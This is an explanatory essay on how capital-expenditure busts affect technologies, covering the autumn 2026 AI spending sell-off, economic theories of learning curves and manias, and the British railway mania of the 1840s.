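# Capital-expenditure busts and what happens to the technology afterwards

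## What a bust can interrupt

A capital-expenditure bust is a large and lasting fall in companies' spending on a technology's physical equipment. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a year's spending on assets that last beyond that year, such as track, cable, buildings and chips. Railways had several busts in the nineteenth century, and telecom fiber had one after 2000. In both industries many investors lost their money, but trains kept running and the fiber kept carrying data.

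Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in capital-expenditure busts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI) expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense.

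A retrenchment is a cut of any size in planned or actual AI capex. A company that planned to raise its spending by 60% but raises it by 40% has retrenched, although it is still spending more than the year before. In a bust, actual spending falls a long way and stays down.

### Share prices, credit and building

Share prices, credit and building can fall separately, as they did in the autumn of 2026, although newspapers mostly use "bust" for a fall in share prices. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy share index, lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors disliked the scale of AI spending. Six days later the S&P 500, a broader index, fell 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon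 had each just signalled that they would keep spending on data centers and chips.

Credit had started to shrink earlier. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. It also cites an estimate that debt pays for a third of AI capex. By November some banks were reluctant to lend even when Google or Anthropic backed the loan, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The pullback was sharpest for neoclouds, the newer companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Credit rarely disappears all at once, though. The neocloud Nebius, for example, dropped plans for a high-yield bond in October but took out a $3.5 billion secured loan the same month.

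Construction had not fallen. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported a mid-October forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. That forecast predates the worst of the sell-off, and by November other analysts were trimming theirs. But these analysts are outsiders, and there is no retrenchment until the companies themselves change their plans.

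Does a share crash lead to less building? Economists have argued about this for a long time, and the evidence is mixed. Blanchard, Rhee and Summers (1990), in *The Stock Market, Profit and Investment*, studied American companies from 1900 to 1988. They started from the ratio of companies' market value to the cost of replacing their capital, which economists call *q*, and split it in two:

*q* = *V/K* = (*F/K*) × (*V/F*)

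*V* is market value, *K* is the replacement cost of the capital, and *F* is "fundamentals", the present value of the profits the capital should earn. If managers trust their own view of future profits, only *F/K* should move investment. If they follow the market, *V/F* should matter just as much. Nobody can observe *F*, so the three economists used stand-ins such as dividends. Investment responded to both ratios, but more strongly to *F/K*. The difference was not statistically significant, but they argued that the stand-ins made it look smaller than it was.

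They also looked at two crashes. Investment did not fall substantially after the 1987 crash, which fits the idea that managers ignored the market. The years around 1929 fit no simple hypothesis. Managers have reason to ignore a crash because share prices move with investor sentiment as well as with news about profits. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Shleifer, Morck and Vishny, 1990) starts from this point. But managers also have reasons to pay attention to share prices. In the 1990s, rising shares made managers more optimistic and investment easier to finance, and business investment climbed, according to *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble* (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2003).

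How much a bust interrupts investment depends largely on whether a company needs outside money. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its likely pace, has argued that AI shares could crash without investment falling much, because the revenues of the largest data-center companies (the hyperscalers) don't vary much with the business cycle. Todd has since called this less plausible than it once seemed, because debt now funds more of the building and capex has grown relative to revenue. Company accounts support his revised view, since of the five companies behind the $828 billion, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 than it spent on capital investment.

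### Four things "the trend" can mean

People who ask whether a bust would end "the trend" in AI may mean any of four measures. The technical frontier is the best performance anyone has achieved, such as the most data sent over one fiber or the most capable AI model. Unit cost is the price of a fixed amount of service, such as a ton-mile of freight or a given level of AI performance. Installed capacity is the stock of working assets. Use is the amount of service people consume.

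The technical frontier and unit cost can move differently after a bust. A bust can slow or stop the frontier but hardly ever reverses it, because past records still stand. One well-funded laboratory may be enough to keep it advancing. Unit cost may fall faster than before the bust. If a bankrupt company's creditors sell its network for a tenth of what it cost, the buyer can charge customers much less and still make money. Prices then fall without any improvement in the technology, so a price series from the years just after a bust is poor evidence of technical progress.

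How much use can grow after a bust depends on how much spare capacity there was when building stopped. Where companies have overbuilt, as with the dark fiber (cable laid but carrying no signal) of the early 2000s, use can grow for years without new construction. Where capacity is already full, use can grow only if companies add equipment or get more service from existing equipment. AI in November 2026 looked more like the second situation. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, found that companies renting out AI chips were reporting customers lined up for years while analysts were lowering their spending forecasts. These companies have an interest in reporting strong demand, and customers can leave a queue. But if the queues are real, an AI bust would limit use sooner than the fiber bust did.

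### The stock and flow rule

Installed capacity is the one measure of the four that follows from simple arithmetic. Capex is a flow, so much money per year. Capacity is a stock, which the flow tops up and wear runs down. Next year's capacity equals this year's, minus what owners scrap, plus spending divided by the price of a unit:

*K*(next year) = *K* − *dK* + *I/p*

Here *K* is capacity in units, *d* is the share of it that owners scrap each year, *I* is spending and *p* is the price per unit.

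Two hypothetical stocks each hold 100 units when spending falls by 60%, cutting purchases from 50 new units a year to 20. The first stock loses 4% a year, roughly what one might expect of something long-lived, so it loses 4 units, gains 20 and ends the year at 116. The second loses 20% a year, so the 20 new units only replace those lost and the stock stops growing. If units also become 30% cheaper, the same reduced budget buys 20 ÷ 0.7, or about 28.6 units, and the second stock grows by about 9.

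| Share scrapped each year | Growth before the cut | Growth after a 60% cut | Growth after the cut, units 30% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 46 | 16 | about 25 |
| 20% | 30 | 0 | about 9 |

The same cut in spending therefore affects technologies very differently. The long-lived stock needs only 4 of its 50 yearly units to maintain capacity, so spending could fall by 92% before capacity shrank. For the short-lived stock, the limit is 60%. Track and fiber ducts belong with the long-lived stock. AI servers are closer to the short-lived stock because better hardware keeps making them obsolete, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes.

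Prices can also rise. If units become 30% more expensive after the cut, the budget buys about 15 of them and the short-lived stock shrinks by nearly 5. Something like this was happening to AI hardware in 2026. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 capex from 50% to 60% mainly because it expected servers to cost more, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Component shortages had pushed up quoted prices, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. The extra spending may not buy any more servers. Likewise, if hardware prices fell along with capex, capacity would fall by less than the headline figure suggested.

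The rule is a simple version of what national statisticians call the perpetual inventory method. According to the OECD, the method requires a starting stock, a long record of investment volumes and prices, and estimates of how long assets last or how fast they depreciate. Those estimates of asset lives and depreciation cause the most trouble. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2024), in *Measuring Capital and Multi-factor Productivity*, calculated that applying other G7 countries' assumptions about depreciation and retirement to the United States would shrink its measured net capital stock by up to a third. Growth rates of the services that capital provides would change less. If statisticians' assumptions can differ that much for ordinary buildings and machines, any single figure for the scrapping rate of AI hardware deserves suspicion.

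Two complications weaken the effect of a bust in its first years, and both matter for AI in particular. First, money spent this year often pays for a building that opens next year or later. Todd argues that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in computing power, so a cut might not have much effect for a couple of years. Second, owners choose when to scrap their machines. A company that can no longer afford new ones may run its old ones for longer, and then scrapping (*d*) falls along with investment (*I*).

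Neither can sustain a trend that depends on very fast growth, even if capacity keeps rising. In the example, the long-lived stock grows by 16 units after the cut, down from 46 before it. The computing power that developers use to train leading AI models has been growing about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that without continued investment this growth would slow substantially, and gains in capability would depend more on better algorithms.

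### Cause or symptom

If AI capex falls by half and models then improve more slowly, the order of events fits two explanations equally well. The loss of funding may have slowed progress, or spending may have fallen because investors noticed that models were already beginning to disappoint.

The fiber bust was at least partly a symptom of disappointing demand, not of bad technology. Companies laid cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year when it was only doubling, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. An article in Asia Times predicts that the AI boom will also end from within, perhaps because larger models stop improving so quickly or because a leading company's earnings fall short. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025) points out that companies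 can fail under their debts even if AI grows fast, if that growth is slower than they had hoped.

Some triggers of a bust have little to do with the technology. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reported that the sell-off of November 5, 2026 came two days after American voters rejected data centers. If local bans stopped construction, the drop in building would be almost no evidence of whether AI models were still getting better. A recession or a rise in interest rates could also reduce spending and research together, without either decline causing the other.

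A historical case can't show how a technology would have developed without the bust. A technology that stalls afterwards might have stalled anyway. When one keeps improving, as railways and fiber did, we learn that progress can survive a bust of that kind, but not how much faster the technology would have improved had the investment continued. One such case is also weak evidence about technologies with different scrapping rates or capital needs.

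Researchers can identify the effect of a shock more reliably when it hits some firms and spares others for reasons unconnected with their inventions. In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Nanda and Nicholas (2014) compared American counties where banks were in much worse trouble with those where they were healthier. Firms in the more distressed counties produced fewer and weaker innovations, especially in capital-intensive industries, which suggests much more strongly that the loss of credit was a cause. The damage to the country as a whole was milder because enough research-intensive firms were in healthier counties or needed less capital. National innovation can therefore progress steadily even when firms that lost their banks suffer real harm. It is less clear that AI would be protected in the same way, because a few companies do so much of the spending.

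When AI spending falls, the reason matters about as much to forecasters as the size of the drop. If funding falls because lenders can't take on more loans, forecasters should subtract what the lost money would have bought. If it falls because new models are hardly better than old ones, they should also expect less from each remaining dollar.

### Capability and ownership

Whether capability keeps growing after a bust is a separate question from who ends up owning the assets, though people often confuse the two. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the policy research group Takshashila Institution, makes a similar distinction between whether AI works as a technology and whether today's bets pay off. Under the stock and flow rule, when a neocloud defaults and its chips pass to a lender or a buyer, *K* does not change as long as somebody keeps them running. The research firm Gartner, cited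 by Mills, predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will cease to operate independently by 2030. That could happen with no loss of computing power, or it could happen during a collapse in new orders, which would hold back capability no matter who owned the existing chips.

The losses also need not fall evenly on chip makers, data-center landlords and model developers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that bubble risk can arise in one layer of the AI economy and not in another.

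Evidence on capability comes from long records of price, performance and traffic in older technologies, from measurements of how much AI progress is due to computing power and how much to better methods, and from forecasts that assume slower growth in computing power. Evidence on ownership comes mostly from company accounts, loan terms, bankruptcies and the prices of used assets.

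## What economic theory predicts

Economists disagree about what makes a technology cheaper. Some tie the fall in cost to how much an industry has produced, others to how much time has passed. The two theories predict nearly the same costs while output grows steadily. When output falls in a bust, the first predicts that costs will decline more slowly, while the second predicts that they will keep declining at the same pace.

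### Output or time

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of airplane falls in a regular way as a plant builds more of them. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products. Wright's law is the general version: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning everything the industry has made so far. As a formula,

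*C* = *aX*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is unit cost, *X* is cumulative output, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets the speed of learning. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, *b* is about 0.32.

Suppose an industry has made 100 units in total and now makes 100 a year. It doubles its cumulative output in one year, and unit cost falls by 20%. If yearly output drops to 25, the same fall takes four years. The next 20% fall takes eight years, because the industry has to make another 200 units to double its cumulative output again.

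Under Wright's law, progress slows once output stops growing, even if output does not fall. At a constant 100 units a year, successive 20% cost reductions take one year, two years and four years. A technology can therefore improve at a steady yearly rate only if its output keeps growing, and even a mild cutback could end that steady improvement.

A time-based trend has a different formula:

*C* = *Ae*⁻ᵐᵗ

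Here *t* is time in years, *A* is the cost at the start and *m* is the yearly rate of decline. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, is the best-known trend of this kind. If cost was falling by 20% a year before the bust, it keeps falling at that rate afterwards, whatever happens to output.

A gloomier possibility, which economists link to a researcher named Goddard, is that unit cost depends only on yearly output, through economies of scale. If each doubling of yearly output cuts unit cost by 20%, a three-quarters drop in yearly output would raise unit cost by 56%. Wright's law rules out such a rise because it assumes that an industry keeps everything it has learned.

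Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these formulas and three others on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For each past year, they fitted every formula only to the earlier data, forecast later costs and measured the error. Wright's law forecast best, but the time-based trend was close behind. Goddard's formula did worse in short-range forecasts. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

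The two formulas nearly tie because they describe the same curve when cumulative output grows at a steady rate, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out decades ago. If cumulative output *X* grows at rate *g*, it is proportional to *e*ᵍᵗ. Wright's formula then makes cost proportional to *e*⁻ᵇᵍᵗ, which is a time-based trend with *m* = *bg*. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in cumulative output in almost every case. They also noted that yearly output rarely fell by much in their data, so their test provides little evidence about busts.

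Ordinary ups and downs in output don't help much either, because cumulative output smooths them away. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) calculated in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that if output grows at an average rate *g* and its growth has variance σ², the growth of cumulative output has variance of about σ² × tanh(*g*/2). For an industry growing by 10% a year, swings of 20 percentage points in output growth shrink to swings of about 4.5 points in the growth of cumulative output.

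Their data covered 51 technologies, and again the two laws forecast about equally well. Neither was clearly better even for the five technologies with the most erratic cumulative output. A time trend fitted the yearly cost changes better for laser diodes, wind turbines and polystyrene, Wright's law fitted better for titanium sponge, and the two were almost tied for magnesium.

Even if a technology's costs follow a trend over time, they may not catch up with it after a bad spell. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which cost changes each year by an average amount plus a shock, starting from the previous year's level. If a bust sets a technology back two years, the model's best forecast is that improvement resumes at about the old rate but stays roughly two years behind the old trend.

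### A test from the Second World War

Separating the laws properly requires output that rises and then falls for reasons unrelated to cost. American war production comes close, since the army ordered more vehicles because it was fighting a war, not because they had become cheaper, and later cut its orders. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) gathered 152 monthly series on labor productivity in ship, aircraft and vehicle production, along with cost data on more than 500 military products and indices of contract prices.

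They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. Time accounted for a third of the fall in labor per unit, 54% of the fall in contract prices and 60% of the fall in unit costs. Once they allowed for both, the level of monthly output had a negligible effect, which is evidence against the theory that scale alone sets cost.

One of their examples is the M-20 armored car. Ford's output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car continued to fall. By contrast, an earlier study by Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when the plant scaled down production of the B-17 bomber. That was not the general pattern, though products differed widely. The contract-price result is also fragile, because the effect of experience disappears if each category of contract has its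 own time trend.

The theories predict very different costs for the hypothetical industry above when output drops from 100 units a year to 25. The second row assumes that half of the normal 20% fall in cost would have come from time and half from experience.

| What drives unit cost | Cost after one year | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 20% lower | 59% lower |
| Time and experience equally | 14% lower | 43% lower |
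| Experience alone (Wright's law) | 7% lower | 20% lower |
| Yearly output alone | 56% higher | 56% higher |

If the wartime split holds elsewhere, a deep bust slows progress substantially but doesn't stop it. The figures for time are probably too optimistic, however. "Time" in these studies covers every source of progress other than making the product itself, such as research elsewhere, better materials and skills borrowed from other industries. Much of that needs funding. Federal research spending grew very fast during the war, and the economists had no monthly figures to separate its effect. A bust that also closed laboratories could slow the time-based trend as well.

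### The crash as a turning point

Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, argues that a crash changes who directs investment. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting roughly half a century. During the first half, which Perez calls installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology and its infrastructure, and speculation builds until prices crash. During the second half, which she calls deployment, established producers take over from financiers and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

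Deployment depends on new rules and institutions, which governments and businesses work out during a turning point between the two periods. Perez says this turning point may last a few years or much longer, and a country that fails to work them out can stay stuck in it. The theory is therefore mainly about how the technology is used and who benefits from it. It implies much less about the technical frontier, which may advance quickly during the speculative years and more slowly once the technology is widespread.

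Perez's account fits several famous cases, but five is a small sample, and all five technologies succeeded because one that crashed and never recovered would not count as a revolution. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) points out, about research on technological revolutions generally, that investors at the time couldn't know which technologies would succeed. The turning point in Perez's account also has no fixed length. If deployment may begin two years after a crash or fifteen, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

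### When society gains what investors lose

Randall Morck, a finance economist, argues that manias may correct a persistent market failure. Companies do too little research because they capture only part of the benefit of their inventions, which other companies copy or build on. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, puts the return on corporate research at 10–15% a year for the company and well over 40% for society.

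Suppose a project would earn 8% for the company and 40% for society, but the company's capital costs 10%. A careful manager would turn it down. In a mania, investors copying one another may fund it anyway. They lose money, but society can still gain because the knowledge and equipment remain. Morck's examples are electric power grids after 1929 and the internet after 2000.

Morck thinks poorly of patents and subsidies, the usual alternatives to relying on manias, because patents can block later inventors and officials are bad at picking winners. Investors cannot properly value a radically new technology because nobody knows the numbers they would need. They instead imitate whoever seems to be succeeding, which leads to a mania when enough of them do it.

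The estimated social return on research by listed companies offers some support. It fell from the mid-1990s as capital flooded in, as expected if the money was filling a gap, but the margins of error are wide. The argument is also about research, and much of the money in a capex boom buys more of something that already exists. Society gains far less from a fourth cable along the same route than from a new way of sending light through the first. The case for a mania therefore depends on how much of the money pays for learning, which Morck does not estimate.

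William Janeway, an economist and former venture capitalist, makes a related argument from financial history. Nobody can predict what a revolutionary technology will earn, so investors who required a sound calculation would rarely fund one. Early backers invest because they hope to sell their shares in a rising market, before anyone knows whether the business works. Speculation thus funds experiments and networks that ordinary investors would have refused.

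Janeway argues that whether a bubble is useful depends on what people speculate on and where the money comes from. A bubble in railway shares can leave railways behind, while a bubble in existing houses leaves little that is new. Losses confined to shareholders also do less harm than losses that spread through banks. Morck agrees that the damage is more likely to stay within the stock market when a mania creates less credit.

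Janeway also gives a counterexample. In 1882 London investors rushed into electric lighting shares, led by those of the Brush company. Within a year the company's technology no longer stood out and its lamp patent looked doubtful. London's financiers then shunned electrical engineering for years, while America and Germany moved ahead. A bubble that comes before the technology is ready can delay it, and the equipment left behind does little to make up for the delay.

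### Overbuilding without folly

An industry can overbuild even if everyone in it is sensible. When nobody knows the size of a market, companies keep adding capacity because they find buyers for each new batch, and they can discover the limit only by building past it. The last round of building was a reasonable bet, even though it looks foolish in hindsight.

*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) applies this idea to share prices. For example, a share might pay a dividend that has been growing but will stop growing on some unknown date. If the dividend has reached $5 and the interest rate is 5%, the share is worth $100 without further growth. While growth continues, buyers pay more, perhaps $130, because the dividend may keep growing. On the day growth stops, the price drops to $100, even though the dividend has not fallen.

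In a fuller version of the model, companies add capital as fast as they can until the economy reaches an unknown limit and then stop, so investment collapses just as capacity peaks. Zeira also observed that prices after many crashes were still higher than at the start of the boom. That suggests profits had risen and investors had only overestimated how much they would rise.

*Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004) fits a similar model to American telecom from the early 1970s onwards. In the model, companies know what customers will pay but not how many customers there are. The longer the market grows without reaching its limit, the higher that limit probably is, so companies have good reason to become more optimistic. With the paper's chosen values, each doubling of capacity carries roughly a one-in-three chance of overshooting demand.

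They reached the surprising conclusion that telecom capacity had grown too slowly. A company that builds reveals something about demand to all its rivals but bears the cost alone, so companies build less than would be best for the industry as a whole. This conclusion deserves some skepticism because the model assumes that companies can learn about demand only by building. In reality they could have measured internet traffic, and many of them believed a growth rate that was plainly wrong. The model also assumes that capacity takes a year to build, while large telecom projects took about two. With longer delays, more unwanted capacity is already under construction when companies learn that demand is weak.

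For AI, the most important simplification in both models is that equipment never wears out, so capacity stays at its peak when building stops. AI servers are short-lived, so an industry that overbuilt and then stopped buying them could go from too much capacity to too little within a few years.

Pástor and Veronesi propose another way a crash could be rational, in which share prices fall because a technology is succeeding. While an invention is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only its own investors. As wide adoption becomes likely, the whole economy comes to depend on it. Investors can no longer avoid that risk by diversifying, so they demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns that fit this theory in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in technology shares around 2000. American productivity growth also sped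 up after technology shares reached their low in 2002.

If they are right, a crash could be good news about the technology. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that the result depends on an odd assumption, that the economy has a single fixed date on which to adopt the technology or reject it forever. Under that assumption, prices rise and then crash. When the economy can adopt at whatever time is best, prices climb steadily under the original settings. The theory also fits the dot-com crash poorly, because it requires expected profits to have been rising while share prices fell, and in fact profitability fell sharply too.

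This strong objection weakens one explanation of share crashes but does not affect the overbuilding models. That explanation could also be checked against the AI sell-off of autumn 2026, which came after the paper. It would be worth reconsidering if forecasts of AI companies' profits kept rising as their shares fell.

### How a bust can do damage

The most direct damage is to what people have learned. Wright's law assumes that experience lasts forever, but teams break up and skills fade. Economists allow for this by treating experience as a stock that wears away, much like the equipment in the stock and flow rule:

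*Z*(next year) = δ*Z* + *Q*

*Z* is useful experience, *Q* is the year's output and δ is the share of old experience that survives. If an industry with 100 units of experience loses 20% of it a year, it must produce 20 units a year to stay at 100. Producing 25 units raises its experience to 105, while producing only 15 lowers it to 95 and raises its costs.

When Lafond and colleagues accounted for forgetting in their wartime estimates, the fit improved only slightly and their main result barely changed. But wartime factories mostly stayed open and made fixed designs in large numbers. A research team that breaks up before finishing its work may lose more knowledge.

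When a team breaks up, some of its knowledge will move with its members to other companies. Studies of older industries differ on how easily this happens. Knowledge passed readily between memory-chip makers, even across borders, but only weakly between wartime shipyards.

Progress can also slow before output falls. A cheaper production method is worth more to a company that expects to make a million units than to one that expects to make a thousand. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied the chemical industry and found the closest link between experience and falling cost in products that had their own research projects. They argued that past output led managers to expect high future output, which made the research worth paying for. If so, a bust slows progress as soon as managers cut their production plans, even if the factories are still busy.

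Losses also make capital scarce for good projects. The best evidence is the study, described earlier, of distressed banks during the Depression. Straub and Ulbricht (2013), in *Credit Crunches, Information Failures, and the Persistence of Pessimism*, explain why such a shortage might last. Normally, an investor who learns that a project is good buys into it, and the rising price tells others that it is good. After a financial crisis, that investor may have no money to buy with. The price then stays low, other people take it as bad news, and they remain pessimistic even after the original cause has passed.

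Finally, a boom can take money and talent from better uses, since engineers who spend five years on a fashionable technology are not working on anything else. This diversion happens during the boom, and the bust may ease it by releasing people and equipment. It is still a problem for Morck's argument, because if a mania mostly moves research from one field to another, the returns in the favored field greatly overstate society's gain. Morck worries that government subsidies draw talent away from more innovative companies but doesn't apply the same worry to manias.

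### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories can be true of the same bust. An industry may overbuild for sensible reasons, leave useful assets behind and still lose its best research teams. The useful question for each historical case is which effects were large.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based trend | Unit cost keeps falling at its old yearly rate while output is far below its peak | Cost falls more slowly, in line with the slower growth of cumulative output |
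| Perez's turning point | Use spreads more widely after the crash, with operating companies leading investment | Most of the spread comes before the crash, or use stalls for decades |
| Productive bubble | New companies build on assets and knowledge whose first backers lost money | The assets lie unused, or investors avoid the technology for years |
| Rational overbuilding | Spare capacity appears at the crash, and demand later grows into it | Building stops while capacity is still full |
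| Lasting damage | Firms that lost their funding fall behind similar firms that kept it, even after credit returns | Research teams regroup elsewhere and the technical frontier hardly slows |

For the first row, labor hours per unit and physical measures, such as how much data one fiber can carry, are more reliable evidence than market prices, which fire sales can distort. The date of the first slowdown also matters, because lost funding can't explain a slowdown that began while spending was still rising.

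## Railways after the crashes of the nineteenth century

Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, the 1840s and the 1860s. Investors in the 1830s lines despaired of them for several years, but the lines then paid good dividends. Many people decided that the panic of 1837 had been premature. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that these returns misled investors in the 1840s, who had seen earlier skeptics proved wrong. They funded a boom about twice as large, and most of them lost heavily.

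### The mania of the 1840s

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament for each line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Historians therefore know both how much people wanted to build each year and how much they built. The figures below come from Odlyzko's tables, with miles opened calculated as the yearly change in miles in service.

| Year | Miles authorized | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles opened |
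|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 105 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 104 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 293 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 595 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 909 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 1,400 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 687 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 589 |

Share prices peaked in July 1845, authorizations in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. A leading index of railway shares fell from 167.9 at its peak to 60.5 in October 1849, a loss of 64%. Companies opened most of the new track while prices were falling. Railway investment reached 7.3% of Britain's GDP at its height, a far larger share than the AI build-out's share of American GDP in 2026.

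Spending eventually collapsed to £9.7 million by 1852, 78% below the peak. That was still about twice what companies had spent each year just before the mania, and the network grew by almost 5% a year through the 1850s.

Much of what Parliament authorized never appeared. It approved about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, and by 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300, or 54% of that. (Odlyzko's own figure of about 60% seems to include the 2,000 miles that existed already.)

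### Why building continued

Most new companies sold their shares on installment. A buyer might put down £2 for a £20 share and promise the other £18, which the company would demand in "calls" as construction went on. This let people speculate with little money. If investors thought a fully paid share would be worth £22, the £2 stake would be worth £4.

Most of the money was still owed when the crash came. Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, found that the 186 new railway companies listed in London at the end of 1845 had issued shares with a face value of £158.0 million but had collected only £15.6 million. The companies made their calls for the unpaid money mainly between 1846 and 1848. If a shareholder was two months late, the company could sue for the money or start the process of confiscating the share. Some shareholders did not pay, more often when the call was larger than the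 share would be worth after paying it. But enough of them paid to keep construction going.

The calls themselves pushed share prices down. In the week of a call, a share fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares, probably because investors were selling some shares to pay the calls on others. When Campbell measured over five weeks, the fall was about half as large. Because the calls funded construction, building was one of the things that depressed railway shares for a few years.

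Companies also had good reason to finish lines they had started. Suppose a line will cost £1 million and its directors learn, after spending £600,000, that it will earn only £20,000 a year. That is a 2% return on the full cost but 5% on the remaining £400,000, and abandoning the line would earn nothing. Odlyzko gives this as the main reason spending in 1850 was still as high as in 1845, although hardly any shareholders were enthusiastic about it.

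Many investors also stayed confident in the railways for longer than the share index suggests. They blamed low share prices on companies' calls for further payment on existing shares, and expected prices to recover once the calls stopped. Railway investment was still £33.1 million in 1848, even though Britain had come close to a general financial collapse the previous autumn. Investors lost confidence only in 1849, when companies sharply cut dividends and the public learned that George Hudson, the industry's most powerful figure, had falsified accounts.

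In October 1848, several leading companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. Parliament later made it easier to abandon lines altogether. Under the *Abandonment of Railways Act, 1850*, in the Irish Statute Book, a company could apply to drop an authorized line, whether or not work had begun, if the holders of three-fifths of its shares agreed.

### Why shareholders lost

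Hudson's fraud hid the losses more than it caused them. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) attributes them to lines that cost more and earned less than promised. Promoters typically told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50 to 100% more, and seem to have brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year.

These errors compounded each other. Investors expected running expenses to take 40% of revenue of £2,000 a mile, leaving £1,200, a 6% return on a construction cost of £20,000. In fact expenses took about half of revenue, so a line with revenue of £1,250 a mile kept £625, a return of about 2% on a construction cost of £30,000.

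Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, put the average return on capital in 1850 at 1.9% for new railway companies, though they had accounts for only six of them. Established companies earned 3.3%, down from 4.7% in 1843. By 1847, dividends across the industry had risen to 7.0% of the money shareholders had paid in, but they fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850.

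Construction costs fell very little after the collapse. The average for the whole network was £35,200 a mile in both 1849 and 1850, and £35,100 in 1851. Odlyzko takes this as evidence that corruption had not added much to costs, because by then investors were watching closely and professional accountants were checking the books. The same figures imply that the roughly 900 miles added between 1849 and 1851 cost about £34,000 a mile, so costs on new lines were only slightly lower, even though an average over every line ever built would be slow to show a fall.

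Britain's railway network tripled between 1844 and 1851, but the cost of building a new mile did not fall as Wright's law would predict. If it had fallen by 20% with each doubling of the network, a new mile would have cost about £25,000 by 1851. Land was expensive, and experience in building railways does little to reduce its price. Engineers also built for high speeds, and lines had to avoid crossing roads on the level.

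Campbell and Turner do not think the managers were to blame. They compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by expanding, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would be better off if nobody expanded. The London and South Western, for example, had no competitor on the route from London to Southampton in 1843, but by 1850 three rivals had built connections that let passengers make most or all of the journey on other companies' trains.

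To measure this, they took the railway timetables for 1843 and 1850, removed one stretch of line at a time and used a computer to find the next shortest way between every pair of stations. They then estimated how the 1843 companies would have fared under different strategies. On average, a company that neither merged nor built would have faced no outside competition on 46% of its routes in 1850. With the actual mergers but no new building, the figure would have been 55%. With both the mergers and the new building, it was 66%. Larger companies also earned higher returns.

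The comparison is good evidence that not expanding was dangerous, but weaker evidence that managers were right to build everything they did. Having fewer competitors does not necessarily mean more profit, and the largest companies may have earned more because they already owned the best trunk lines. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that the York and North Midland, one of Hudson's companies, earned its shareholders 10.1% on its older network in 1850 but lost 0.3% on the lines it added during the mania. It is hard to believe that all of those lines were worth having as a defense against competitors.

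Scholars also dispute whether investors were irrational. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, calculates that they were implicitly counting on industry revenues of £30–50 million in 1850. Actual revenues were £12.7million that year and only £26.4 million by 1860. Campbell replies that the new shares were not expensive by the standards of the day. They needed to pay a dividend of about 5.3% to match other companies, and established railways were paying more than 7%. On this view, investors' mistake was to assume that 7% dividends would last while so many new railways were being built.

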